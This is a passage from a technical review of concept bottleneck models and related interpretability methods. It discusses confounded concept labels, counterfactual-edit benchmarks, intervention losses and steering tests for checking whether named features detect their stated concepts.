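Without explanations, the agents tended to rely on colour, the easiest property to learn. Agents given explanations relied on whichever property the sentences described, although the rewards had not changed.

This worked because the confound affected the rewards but not the words. The object with the unique colour always had the unique shape too, so the rewards could not separate colour from shape. But the particular colours and shapes, drawn from 19 colours and 11 shapes, changed between episodes, so a red object might be a triangle in one and a square in another. An agent that represented only shape could not have predicted the word "red". Lampinen and colleagues note in a footnote that uniqueness is always confounded,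 but the feature values recombine, which allows the agent to disentangle them. If every red object had been a triangle, sentences about colour would presumably have helped much less.

Other experiments in the same paper make it unlikely that the sentences helped merely by giving the agents more to learn. On a version of the task without the confound, agents with explanations chose correctly 91% of the time, compared with 62% for agents without them. Sentences picked at random from all possible sentences did not help, and neither did giving the agents the correct sentences as input.

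The result is also encouraging for auxiliary concept losses, because the agents used what they had learned from the sentences when choosing an object, even though nothing forced them to. However, each condition had only three training runs, and the evidence comes from the agents' choices, not their internal features. The sentences were also always correct, because a program wrote them from the true state of the world. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that large pretrained models could supply some descriptions in other settings, but warn that these models may lack access to the causal structure of the task.

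### Testing the condition

The successes and failures are consistent with a requirement that the training data include enough correctly labeled examples where the concept appears without its correlate, or the correlate without the concept. The agents' data met this requirement in nearly every episode. The bird data mostly fail it, because two birds of the same species must have the same labels.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, tested this almost directly. They trained concept bottleneck models on 10,000 synthetic images, each showing three playing cards. The concepts were the individual cards, and the task was to name the poker hand. The labels were correct in all three versions of the dataset, which differed only in how the cards were combined. In the first, they drew the three cards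 at random. In the second, they balanced the types of hand, which made some cards appear together more often. In the third, each type of hand had one fixed set of cards, so the two of hearts never appeared without the four of hearts.

Concept accuracy was at least 99.9% in all three versions and highest with the fixed hands. In the saliency maps for the first two versions, about 70% to 80% of the positive evidence for most cards came from the correct card, compared with a third if it were spread evenly. With the fixed hands, the evidence for most cards came from the wrong places. Saliency maps are more convincing here than on the birds because the same method found the correct card in the first two versions.

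Showing concepts in a few different combinations may not be enough for a network to learn to locate each one. In the version with fixed hands, six of the eleven cards appeared in more than one type of hand, but Furby and colleagues name only the four of clubs and the four of spades as cards that the network located properly.

Raman and colleagues also varied the number of concept combinations in the training data. They measured the largest gap between a concept's scores on two real images with the same label for that concept. This gap should be close to zero, and it shrank as training covered more combinations. With half of the available combinations, it was 0.06 on the synthetic shapes and 0.14 on the birds and everyday scenes. But they removed combinations by discarding images, so part of the improvement may come from having more data.

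A 2026 result seems to contradict the early findings on the birds. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained several bottlenecks separately, then connected the concept predictor of one to the final classifier of another. If each model's concept scores carried extra information in an encoding specific to that model, the combination would fail. On the birds, with full concept supervision, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

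This is good evidence against private codes, but it doesn't show that the features detect the right parts of the bird. All the predictors learned from the same labels, so they could all have learned to infer tail colour from the head, and their scores would still be interchangeable. Two "throwing" features that both detect baseball would also pass this test.

### Reweighting and retraining

If the examples that separate two concepts are too rare, one option is to give them more weight in training. Heidemann and colleagues multiplied the loss on images that contained only one of two correlated shapes, and trained a separate network for each concept.

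| Concept and its correlate | Correlation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icosphere, with torus | 0.88 | 93.4% | 97.0% |
| Cube, with cone | 0.89 | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| Icosphere, with torus | 0.94 | 71.9% | 80.6% |
| Cube, with cone | 0.94 | 75.6% | 83.2% |

The best weights were between 12 and 18. In the video example, a weight of 9 would make the 100 unusual clips count as much as the other 900. A feature that detects only baseball would then do no better than chance on the weighted data, so the concept loss would no longer reward it.

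Reweighting needs correct labels for both the concept and its correlate. If a language model labels every baseball clip as throwing, and no other clips, then no clip has only one of the two labels, and there is nothing to reweight. The method also can't help when the true correlation is 1. Heidemann and colleagues caution that they tried it with only one correlated pair at a time, while real datasets usually have many.

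Another approach starts from a finished model. A user reads its list of concepts and deletes the ones that should not influence the answer. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) explains why deletion may not be enough. The remaining concepts may partly encode the deleted ones, or the model may have relied on the deleted concepts so heavily that it performs badly without them. Both could happen in a model that classifies video clips. If its "throwing" feature really detects baseball, baseball will still influence the answer through that feature after the user deletes "baseball" from the list.

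The paper's method, CBDebug, therefore retrains the model after the deletion. It uses the model's own scores for the unwanted concepts as approximate labels for where they occur in the training data. This avoids the main practical obstacle to reweighting, which is having to label the confound by hand. The retraining is meant to keep the model accurate while shifting its reliance to other concepts.

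But the scores are only useful if the features for the unwanted concepts detect what their names suggest. The confound also has to be on the list of concepts. A user can't mark "baseball" as unwanted if the model has no feature with that name and represents baseball only as part of its "throwing" feature.

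## Counterfactual inputs that change the concept and keep the topic

The most direct way to check whether a feature's name is accurate is to edit an input so that only the named concept changes. For example, a researcher could edit the throw out of a baseball clip and leave the field, players and crowd unchanged. The two versions form a *counterfactual pair*. A feature that detects throwing should be active on the original and inactive on the edited clip, while a feature that detects baseball should be active on both. The researcher can compare the model's final answers on the two clips in the same way.

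### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the *causal concept effect* as the expected difference in a model's output between the two versions:

CaCE = E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)]

Here f(x) is the output for input x, C is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, and E is the average. The expression do(C = 1) means setting the concept's value to 1, as an edit does. Without the do, the formula would compare inputs that happen to contain the concept with inputs that don't, which may differ in many other ways. If f is a hidden feature rather than the final output, the same formula measures how the feature responds to the concept.

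Suppose a model scores each of the 1,000 video clips as a sports broadcast using the formula 0.9·N + 0.05·T, where N is 1 for baseball and T is 1 for throwing.

| Clips | Number | Score | Score after adding or removing the throw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball, throwing | 450 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Baseball, no throwing | 50 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Other, throwing | 50 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Other, no throwing | 450 | 0 | 0.05 |

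Adding a throw to any clip raises its score by only 0.05, which is the causal effect of throwing. The average scores make throwing look like the main thing the model relies on, because clips with throwing average 0.86 and clips without it average 0.09, but the other 0.72 of that 0.77 gap comes from baseball.

Goyal and colleagues found an extreme case of this in a network trained to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the training images, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough data, the network learned to ignore colour. Recolouring a bar did not change its answer, so colour had zero causal effect. They also applied TCAV, a method that finds a concept's direction with a linear classifier, much like a probe, and checks whether moving along it raises the output. TCAV gave colour the maximum score of 1.0.

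### Restaurant reviews rewritten by people

Changing a concept in text is harder than recolouring a bar in an image, so for *CEBaB*, Abraham and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to edit 2,299 real restaurant reviews. In each edit, a worker changed what the review said about the food, service, ambiance or noise, or removed any mention of it, and tried to leave everything else alone. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five workers then labelled the four aspects in every text, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. In 99% of cases, the majority agreed that the edit had achieved its goal.

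In these pairs, changing the food from bad to good raised the readers' rating by 1.84 stars on average and the rating predicted by a version of BERT by 1.90. For service, the figures were 0.98 and 1.42, so the model apparently gave service more weight than the readers did.

Abraham and colleagues mainly used the pairs to grade explanation methods. Each method had to estimate how the model's output would change if one aspect changed, without seeing the edited review. They compared the estimated and measured changes by direction, by size, and by the overall distance between the two. They also included a simple baseline, which finds a different real review with the desired combination of aspects and takes the difference between the model's outputs for the two reviews. The table gives the errors of some methods on BERT, where lower is better.

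| Method | Direction | Size | Overall distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Baseline: a similar real review | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Regression on the four aspects | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Repeated erasure of a probe's directions | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

No method clearly beat the baseline on all three measures, and TCAV estimated the direction no better than chance. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the baseline and the regression had information about which way the aspect was changing and TCAV did not. Still, a concept direction that predicts labels well was poor at predicting what would happen when the concept changed.

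### Counterfactuals from a known process

Human rewriting is slow and expensive. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) compared two substitutes. One is to ask a language model to make the edit, and the other, called matching, is to look for an existing text with the desired value. The model's edits gave better explanations on the restaurant reviews.

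A newer benchmark, *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), reverses that ranking. It covers nurses' interviews, medical self-reports and job applications, and it starts from equations instead of existing texts. For the interviews, the equations determine values such as a nurse's age, gender, department and experience of violence at work, with some random noise. GPT-4o then writes an interview from those values, a made-up persona and a template. To create a counterfactual, Toker and colleagues change one value, recompute everything that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the interview again with the same noise, persona and template. They call the result a *structural* counterfactual because it follows from the process that produced the original.

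The study tested eight explanation methods on five models. The second column of numbers shows how often a method correctly ordered the effects of two changes. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Method | Average error (0 is perfect) | Effects ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by a model fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 74% |
| Matching by predicted concepts | 0.44 | 69% |
| Edits by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 49% |
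| Erasing the concept's direction (medical data only) | 0.65 | 46% |

Toker and colleagues argue that language models did well on the restaurant reviews because they edit text much as people do, so testing on those reviews rewards imitating human editors instead of measuring causes. That is plausible, but the new benchmark may also be biased. GPT-4o wrote all of its texts, including those available for matching, so Gemini's edits were the only texts in a different style.

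The winning method also had an advantage when the model to be explained was a fine-tuned DeBERTa, because it measured similarity with a fine-tuned DeBERTa. Its error was 0.16 in that case. For GPT-4o its error was 0.48, close to the 0.52 of matching by predicted concepts.

### Birds with one attribute replaced

These benchmarks grade explanations of a model's output, whereas *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tests supervised concept features themselves. It uses 38,400 realistic generated images of 33 bird species, each with one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. Species corresponds to the topic here because it determines the labels in the usual training data.

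They showed these pictures to concept models trained on ordinary bird photographs. The last column gives the models' concept accuracy on ordinary test photographs.

| Model | Reports the new attribute | Still reports the old one | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, independent training | 41% | 48% | 96.7% |
| Bottleneck, joint training | 34% | 46% | 96.9% |
| Separate network for each concept | 0.4% | 0% | 79.4% |
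| Concept embedding model | 46% | 13% | 81.3% |
| People | 94% | 3% | 82.5% |

The two ordinary bottlenecks predicted the removed attribute more often than the new one. The separate networks never made that mistake, but only because they rarely predicted either attribute. Variants trained on per-image labels or on the annotators' confidence detected the new attribute at most 33% of the time.

Generated pictures may confuse models trained on photographs. However, Bader and colleagues chose their 33 species because an ordinary classifier recognised unaltered generated pictures of them perfectly, so the pictures are at least good enough for identifying species. The concept models' scores on those unaltered pictures would also have been useful.

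Pretraining on far more data helped only partly. CLIP and similar models had to pick one attribute from a group, such as the possible crown colours. The best model chose the new attribute 47% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing and 92% for people. All the models picked the old attribute about two to three times as often as expected by chance. Label-free bottlenecks take their concept labels from such models, so they may inherit the error.

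In the last column of the table, people score lower than the bottlenecks on ordinary photographs. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. The species-level labels agree with what annotators saw in individual photographs only about 82% of the time, so a model that reported only what was visible would score about 82%. Scoring far above that requires inferring attributes from the species, so a concept accuracy of 97% is evidence that the features are misnamed.

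Saralajew and colleagues also covered up body parts and found that the scores of a concept embedding model barely changed. This seems to conflict with the table above, where the same type of model usually stopped predicting the old attribute. Replacing a concept is a stricter test than hiding it, which may explain the difference. Covering a crown only removes the evidence for its colour, whereas a visible yellow crown contradicts the usual colour.

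### What else an edit changes

The quality of a counterfactual pair depends on the edit. Goyal and colleagues assume that one concept can change while all the others stay the same, and they note that this may fail when concepts are mutually exclusive. This assumption is also hard to satisfy for tone, because making a sentence sarcastic requires changing its words or its context.

Human editors also sometimes change more than the target concept. One pair in the restaurant data was supposed to differ only in ambiance, with bad ambiance in one version and no mention of it in the other. The first version is "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and the second is "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The majority labels for ambiance match the instructions, but the overall rating rises from one star to five. Checking the ambiance labels did not catch the error because the unintended change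 was outside that concept.

Better checks also cover the rest of the input. Bader and colleagues asked people whether each bird had changed in other ways, and removed combinations that had changed too much. Toker and colleagues asked whether the same person could have written both texts in a parallel world where only the concept differed. The average rating was 4.44 out of 5.

Structural counterfactuals pose a different problem for testing a feature's name, because they also change whatever the concept influences. In one of Toker and colleagues' pairs, changing a nurse from male to female also moves the nurse from psychiatry to intensive care, because gender influences department in their equations. That is correct for measuring the total effect of gender, but a feature named "gender" that actually detected the department would also respond to this pair. Testing the name requires a pair in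 which the department stays fixed.

The models that make the edits may also have learned the correlation that the edits are supposed to break. When Bader and colleagues asked an image generator for a blue jay with a yellow crown, it drew the usual blue crown. To get a yellow one, they had to generate a second picture, of an ordinary bird with a yellow crown, and keep the two pictures partly linked during the early steps of generation. A language model asked to add a throw to a story about a picnic might likewise add a baseball game.

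Edits by language models also have their own style. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed this in *RATE* with reward models, which score responses and help to train language models. They added typos to film reviews that started with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite each review to start with a consonant. Starting with a vowel should hardly affect a review's score, but in one example the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 because GPT-4o had also corrected the typos.

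The solution is to have the model rewrite the text a second time, so that it starts with a vowel again, and to compare the two rewrites. Both are then free of typos. In the example, both scored −5.6, so the estimated effect of starting with a vowel was zero. Across the dataset, the estimate stayed near zero however many typos were added, while the error from comparing originals with single rewrites grew.

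This matched control works if the unwanted changes, such as typo corrections, are equally likely in both directions and affect the score independently of the concept. It does not work if the model adds baseball along with a throw, because the model would make that change in only one direction and the second rewrite would not cancel it.

Each pair shows an effect only near that one input. A feature might respond to throws in baseball but not to throws in cricket, and a single average would hide the difference. Effects measured from individual pairs are also imprecise. Abraham and colleagues had 176 cases in which two edits of the same review had the same goal. In most cases, the two ratings differed by no more than one star, but improving the noise level described in a review had an average effect of only 0.72 stars.

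Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, reduce this noise by combining many pairs. They have a language model edit the concepts in each question, then fit one statistical model to all the answers, assuming that related concepts have effects of similar size. The direction of an effect can differ between questions, so opposite effects do not cancel out. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job. It chose the younger candidate 74% of the time when that candidate was a woman and 30% of the time after the candidates swapped genders, but its explanations never mentioned gender.

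### The double test

Counterfactual inputs can test a supervised feature in two ways. The feature's value should change when the concept changes within a topic, and it should stay the same when only the topic changes. For the "throwing" feature, the first test adds or removes throws while keeping the sport the same. The second turns other clips into baseball clips, or the reverse, without adding or removing throws. The table shows the average change in each feature.

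| Feature | Throwing added, sport unchanged | Changed to baseball, throwing unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Flawless throwing detector | 1 | 0 |
| Throwing detector, wrong on 10% | 0.8 | 0 |
| Baseball only | 0 | 1 |
| Mixture T + 0.5·N | 1 | 0.5 |

Both halves of the test are necessary, because the mixture passes the first and a feature that never changes passes the second. The test also separates the baseball feature from the imperfect throwing detector, even though the two have the same accuracy on the original clips. Real features will rarely have a response of exactly zero in the second half, so it helps to express that response as a share of the response in the first half. The mixture's share is 50%.

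Most existing evidence comes from tests that either change the concept and keep the topic, or change something else and keep the concept. Bader and colleagues' pictures are the first kind of test. Klein's rewriting of opinions about food, which moved a "service" score, is the second kind, as are the stress tests of deception probes and studies that alter the background of a video. Some of the data for running both tests together already exist. The restaurant reviews include edits to food and to service, so a "service" feature should respond to the service edits and ignore the food edits. In the bird pictures, each new attribute appears on an average of 24 species, and its score should be about the same on all of them.

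As with probes, passing the test rules out only the correlates that the edits varied. For example, a detector of flying balls would pass both halves of the test unless some edits added balls that someone had kicked or hit.

It also helps to compare the feature's response with the model's output. If the feature responds to the concept but the output doesn't, the feature's name may be right, but the feature has little influence on the output for those inputs. If the output responds but the feature doesn't, information about the concept is reaching the output through other parts of the network. If both respond, the pair can't show that the feature caused the output to change, because editing the input can alter every feature at once. Testing that requires changing the feature inside the network while keeping the input the same.

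## Interventions on the concept representation

A *concept intervention* changes one feature inside the network and leaves the input unchanged, so any change in the output must come through that feature. With bottleneck models, people usually intervene to correct a mistake. When they see that the model has got a concept wrong, they supply the right value and the model recomputes its answer.

### Correcting a concept by hand

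Koh and colleagues introduced the standard procedure for bottleneck models:

1. Run the input through g, the first part of the model, to get the predicted concepts.
2. Replace one prediction with the concept's true value and keep the others.
3. Run f, the second part, on the edited list to get a new answer.
4. Correct another concept as well, then another, and plot the task error against the number of concepts corrected.

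The true values in these experiments come from the dataset's labels, not from a person. Researchers call a model *intervenable* if its accuracy rises with the number of corrections.

On the knee x-rays, the model grades arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten concepts. Correcting just two of them reduced its typical error from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3. Correcting concepts was more complicated for the birds, because in two of the three training schemes f receives an unbounded score for each concept, and no finite score corresponds to certainty. Koh and colleagues set the score to the 95th percentile of its training values if the concept was present, and to the 5th if it was absent. They corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and only when that part of the bird was visible. Correcting several groups raised accuracy substantially. They call these results optimistic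 because they assumed that experts make no mistakes and that all birds of a species look alike.

The percentile rule can give the model information the user didn't intend to give. The leaky "throwing" score from earlier was 0.95 for throws in baseball and 0.85 for other throws. Of the 1,000 clips, 450 show a throw in baseball and 50 show any other throw, so the 95th percentile is 0.95. When a user tells the model that a cricket clip contains throwing, the rule sets the score to 0.95, which also signals baseball.

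Almudévar and colleagues point out that if a feature can hold information beyond its concept, knowing the concept's true value doesn't determine what value the feature should have. In their experiments, ordinary bottlenecks sometimes made more errors after several corrections. Their own model gives features fixed targets of +3 and −3, which are also the values inserted during corrections. With a weak or medium penalty on extra information, this model generally benefited most from corrections. On the animal photographs, where every model leaked little, all the methods responded almost identically to corrections, which supports leakage as the explanation.

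How f learns also affects a model's response to corrections. In Koh and colleagues' x-ray experiment, the independent bottleneck was slightly less accurate than the others before any corrections and the most accurate after all ten. Its f was the only one that had learned from true concept values, which are what a correction supplies. In a joint model with a very small λ, inserting the true values slightly increased the error. Making f linear also weakened the effect of corrections, even though task and concept accuracy beforehand were about the same. Koh and colleagues could not explain this, but it means that neither task accuracy nor concept accuracy predicts how well a model will respond to corrections.

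An intervention changes the model's value for a concept, not what the concept describes in the world. If swelling often accompanies arthritis without causing it, correcting the value for "swelling" can still improve the predicted arthritis grade. For a correction to be useful, then, the concept only has to help predict the answer.

### Training a network to accept corrections

A common objection to leakage is that overwriting a concept also erases or scrambles any other information its feature carried. Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on the birds with 22 labelled concepts from 7 of the 28 attribute groups. The main leaky model was a *hybrid* bottleneck, which has 500 unnamed units alongside the 22 concept units. These unnamed units can carry any information. An intervention overwrites only the concept units, so it preserves the information in the unnamed units.

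With ordinary joint training, a large hybrid of this kind hardly responded to corrections. Other leaky models, whose training regularly replaced random concepts with their true values, responded well. So leakage alone doesn't prevent useful corrections, and the difference seems to be whether f received true values during training. When all 112 concepts had labels, even the unresponsive designs improved with corrections, though less than a non-leaky bottleneck.

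Espinosa Zarlenga's *intervention loss* builds this practice into training:

L_int = E[L_task(f(g(x | C := c)), y)]

Here g(x | C := c) is the concept layer with every labelled concept set to its true value c, y is the correct answer, and E is the average over the training examples. Each example goes through f twice, once with the predicted concepts and once with the true ones. The weight λ_int sets how much the second pass counts. The extra pass added only about 10% to the training time of a concept embedding model.

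The table compares the hybrid trained with this loss (λ_int = 5) with an independent bottleneck, which served as the non-leaky model.

| Model | Concept AUROC | Task accuracy | Top-five weights shared with the non-leaky model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-leaky bottleneck | 93.90% | 47.6% | 4.45 (between two training runs) |
| Hybrid with intervention loss | 93.65% | 73.3% | 4.31 |
| Hybrid without intervention loss | | | 2.01 |

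Both models score each species with a weighted sum, so for the last column Espinosa Zarlenga took the five units with the largest weights for each species in each model and counted how many were the same. Five units picked at random from the hybrid's 522 would share about 0.05 with the other model's five on average. An overlap of 4.31 is far higher than that, and statistically indistinguishable from the overlap between two non-leaky models that differ only in their random starting point. The hybrid also benefited more from corrections. It was more accurate with only some concepts corrected than the non-leaky model was with all of them corrected.

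Espinosa Zarlenga asks why anyone who considers the non-leaky model interpretable should not consider the hybrid interpretable too. The overlap is good evidence that the two models use their named units in similar ways, but weaker evidence of how much of an answer those units explain. The hybrid is 26 percentage points more accurate, and that gain must come largely from information outside the 22 concepts. Five hundred small weights can add up to a large effect, and an unnamed unit with a small weight can still matter if its values are large. The high AUROC also does not show that the concept units detect the right parts of the bird, because this experiment uses the species-level labels.

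One experiment removed the concept loss. Espinosa Zarlenga chose 22 units in the second-to-last layer of an ordinary network and trained the network with only the task loss and the intervention loss. Concept labels still entered training, because the second pass overwrote the chosen units with them, but no part of the objective compared the units' own values with the labels. The network became intervenable anyway, and the units' own values predicted the matching concepts with an average AUROC of 80.8%, where chance is 50%.

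This probably happens because f has the same weights in both passes. In the pass with true values, f learns what a black wing implies about the species. In the ordinary pass, those weights work best if the unit's own value resembles the true one, so the task loss pushes the unit toward the true value. Espinosa Zarlenga again attributes the result to networks' tendency to learn simple solutions.

The experiment shows that concept labels can shape a unit through the way the network uses it. It also shows that a network can respond to a concept's value without being good at detecting the concept. Correcting these units improved the answers, but the units were much worse at predicting the concepts than the hybrid's units, which were trained with a concept loss and reached 93.65%.

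Espinosa Zarlenga found similar effects of the intervention loss on four other tasks, including one with machine-generated concept labels. However, on a scene dataset with about 20 photographs per category, the hybrid could memorise its training examples, so training randomly switched off 75% of its unnamed units at a time. With only 9 of 85 animal attributes labelled, some models without a separate place for extra information were more accurate than the non-leaky model at first, but lost accuracy as corrections erased the leaked information.

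### How a true value can make the answer worse

The intervention loss covers only the case where every concept has its true value. Someone using a model with 50 concepts will probably check a few. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, who include Espinosa Zarlenga, examine what happens in between. They define the *intervention harm* of correcting a set of concepts S as

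η(S) = R_S − R_∅

where R_S is the average task loss after the corrections and R_∅ is the loss before any. If η(S) is positive, the corrections made the answers worse on average.

According to their theorem, the two conditions that Espinosa Zarlenga had proposed for benign leakage, sufficiency and localisation, do not make corrections safe. For any amount of harm, there is a model that satisfies localisation exactly and sufficiency as closely as desired, but in which correcting a concept raises the expected loss by more than that amount.

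The proof builds such a model. Independent coin flips set the labelled concept C and an unlabelled factor U to 0 or 1, and the correct answer is C + 10·U. The model's prediction of C is wrong 1% of the time. Its unnamed unit stores 1 if U differs from the *predicted* concept and 0 if they are the same, so f recovers U by comparing the unit's value with the predicted concept.

Suppose C and U are both 1, but the model predicts 0 for the concept:

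| | Concept value | Unnamed unit | U as worked out by f | Answer (correct: 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| After correction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Before the correction, the wrong concept value caused only a small error, because the unnamed unit was based on the same wrong value and f could still recover U. The correction fixed the concept but left the unnamed unit unchanged, so f recovered the wrong U and the error grew from 1 to 10. Over all inputs, the average squared error rose from 0.01 to 1, and replacing the 10 with a larger number would make the increase arbitrarily large.

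This model is contrived, and the intervention loss would discourage it. Storing U directly would reduce that loss from 1 to zero. With many concepts, though, the loss places no direct constraint on the states where some are correct and others aren't. To cover those states, Verghese and colleagues add a *monotonic intervention loss*:

L_mono = E[max(0, ℓ(S ∪ {i}) − ℓ(S))]

The training procedure picks a random set of already corrected concepts, S, and one more concept, i. If correcting i as well raises the task loss on a single example, ℓ, the increase becomes a penalty. Otherwise the penalty is zero. The penalty is blocked from changing the concept predictions, so the network has to adapt its unnamed units and f.

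They tested both losses on hybrid models of the birds, using 80 different sets of 50 attributes. This time the labels described individual photographs. For each model, they tried 512 random orders of correction:

- Without either loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average task loss by 0.0198.
- With the intervention loss, the same corrections lowered it by 0.0019. But in 91.2% of the orders, the loss was higher at some point along the way than before any corrections.
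- Adding the monotonic loss reduced that share to 51.4%, and the average worst increase fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004.

The harm was smaller than the percentages suggest, because Verghese and colleagues counted any increase above 0.00000001. An increase of 0.0054 lowers the typical probability that the model gives to the right species by only about half a percent. However, an average can hide large effects on individual photographs, as it does in the constructed example, where the correction changes only 1% of the answers. Species accuracy stayed near 78% throughout. The intervention loss raised the mean squared error of the concept predictions from 0.141 to 0.156, and the monotonic loss reversed part of that increase.

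Corrections did more harm when the chosen attributes left more of the species information unexplained. The researchers suggest that a correction can create a combination of concept values and unnamed information that f never encountered in training. Even without unnamed units, correcting "baseball" while leaving a wrong value for "bat" could produce an unfamiliar combination. A harmful correction is therefore poor evidence that a feature has the wrong name, since f may predict poorly even when given a correct value.

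### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

In a bottleneck, setting one concept leaves the values of the other concepts unchanged, because each has its own unit. In an ordinary language model, the same few thousand numbers represent many concepts, so a researcher has to find a feature for each concept and then check that changing it doesn't alter anything else.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark for this with Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. For cities, these include the continent, country, language and time zone. The test copies a feature's value from one input to another, an operation called an *interchange intervention*:

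1. Run the model on a sentence about Tokyo and record the value of the supposed "continent" feature.
2. Run it on "Paris is in the continent of", but replace the feature's value with the one from Tokyo. The model should now answer "Asia".
3. Make the same replacement while the model completes "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French".

*Cause* is the share of cases where the target attribute changes as intended, and *Iso* is the share where the other attributes stay the same. The final score is their average. The table gives this score on unfamiliar examples, such as new cities, and on new wordings of the prompts.

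| How the method finds a feature | New examples | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the whole representation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Learns features without labels, then selects some with a classifier | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Trains a probe on attribute labels | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Trains on the model's answers after copying | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Also trains other attributes to stay the same | 60.1% | 65.6% |

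On new examples, a probe trained on labels isolated an attribute no better than features learned without labels. Training on the results of interventions helped more, but did not by itself separate the attributes. Intervening on the fourth method's "continent" feature also changed the time zone 62% of the time. Continent and time zone are related like throwing and baseball, in that knowing one makes the other much easier to guess. Requiring other attributes to stay the same removed most of the effect on time zone.

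All five supervised methods that Huang and colleagues tested had difficulty separating country from language and latitude from longitude. The model may represent the attributes in each pair together. It's also debatable whether a perfect feature should separate country from language, because moving a city from France to Japan ought to change the language people speak there. Before running an isolation test, researchers need to decide which attributes should be able to change alone.

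Mueller and colleagues ran a stricter version with their sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden representation as a longer list of features, most of them zero. For each concept value, they picked the feature most correlated with its label and set it to five times its highest normal value. This edit is a form of *steering*, which Madsen and colleagues also use to control Steerling-8B. Mueller and colleagues then used probes on the last layer to measure how far each concept had moved.

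By the usual correlational measures, most features were informative about only one concept. Steering a feature generally changed the intended concept, but it changed unrelated ones too. Mueller and colleagues divided the change in the target by the combined change in all values of the other concepts. The average score ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the autoencoder and the correlation in the training data. Since there were seven to nine other values, a score of 0.4 means that each changed, on average, about a third as much as the target. The edits were extreme, so gentler ones might be more selective.

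One possible explanation is that, as earlier research reported, the features that detect a concept in the input are mostly different from the ones that control it in the output. Selecting a feature by its correlation with labels would then tend to find a detector. Steering two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so interactions between features don't seem to be the cause, and each feature was affecting several concepts by itself.

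These features came from unsupervised autoencoders, and the labels only helped to select them, so the result doesn't transfer directly to features trained on concept labels. *PoolBench* (2026) is somewhat closer to that case. It compares ways of combining a language model's hidden representations into one representation of a concept, such as planning or deference. Representations that detected a concept accurately did not reliably produce steering specific to it. Among the concepts that steering affected, the ratio comparing a neighbouring concept with the target was generally close to 1. A ratio of 1 means that the target changes no more than its neighbour, although *PoolBench* describes these results as reasonably specific.

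Other recent work adds tests that would expose a feature that only tracks a topic. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) tests whether erasing one concept's part of the representation damages other concepts. For image models, *SwordBench* (2026) proposes measuring *collateral damage*, the effect of removing a concept from inputs that don't contain it. A perfect removal should have no such effect. In the video example, removing "throwing" from the 50 baseball clips without a throw should leave the model's answers unchanged. If the feature detects baseball instead, the removal would change some of those answers.

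A test of steering also needs a reliable measure of its result. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) changes a concept's value in a representation while trying to preserve everything else, and checks the result in two ways as the concept becomes more closely tied to another factor. A probe identified the new concept value perfectly however closely the two were tied. On a stricter check against an oracle, the mean squared error rose smoothly from 0.011 to 0.206, though it stayed well below the error of making no change. The probe couldn't detect this growing error in the rest of the representation.

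### When a misnamed feature responds well

A hypothetical bottleneck flags video clips containing a movement that strains the shoulder, and these are exactly the clips with throwing. Its f flags a clip when the "throwing" feature is active. The table shows the accuracy of the flags with three versions of that feature.

| "Throwing" feature | Original clips, before correction | Independent clips, before correction | Either set, after correction |
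|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless throwing detector | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Throwing detector, wrong on 10% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Baseball only | 90% | 50% | 100% |

The last column is the same for every feature because the correction overwrites each feature's value. After a full correction, g's concept predictions no longer affect the answer. The end of an intervention curve therefore measures how f uses the true concept values, together with any unnamed information, and provides no evidence about what the concept features normally detect. A steep improvement doesn't show that a feature detects its named concept either. On the independent clips, the misnamed feature gains 50 points and the imperfect throwing detector gains 10.

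The result would be the same if f were trained on the baseball feature's own values instead of true labels. It would still learn to flag a clip when the feature is active, since 90% of those clips contain throwing. A user could then set the feature to "present" for a snowball fight and get the right answer. The output does use this unit, and the user can control the output through it. But when nobody intervenes, the explanation "flagged because of throwing" is still wrong for every baseball clip without a throw.

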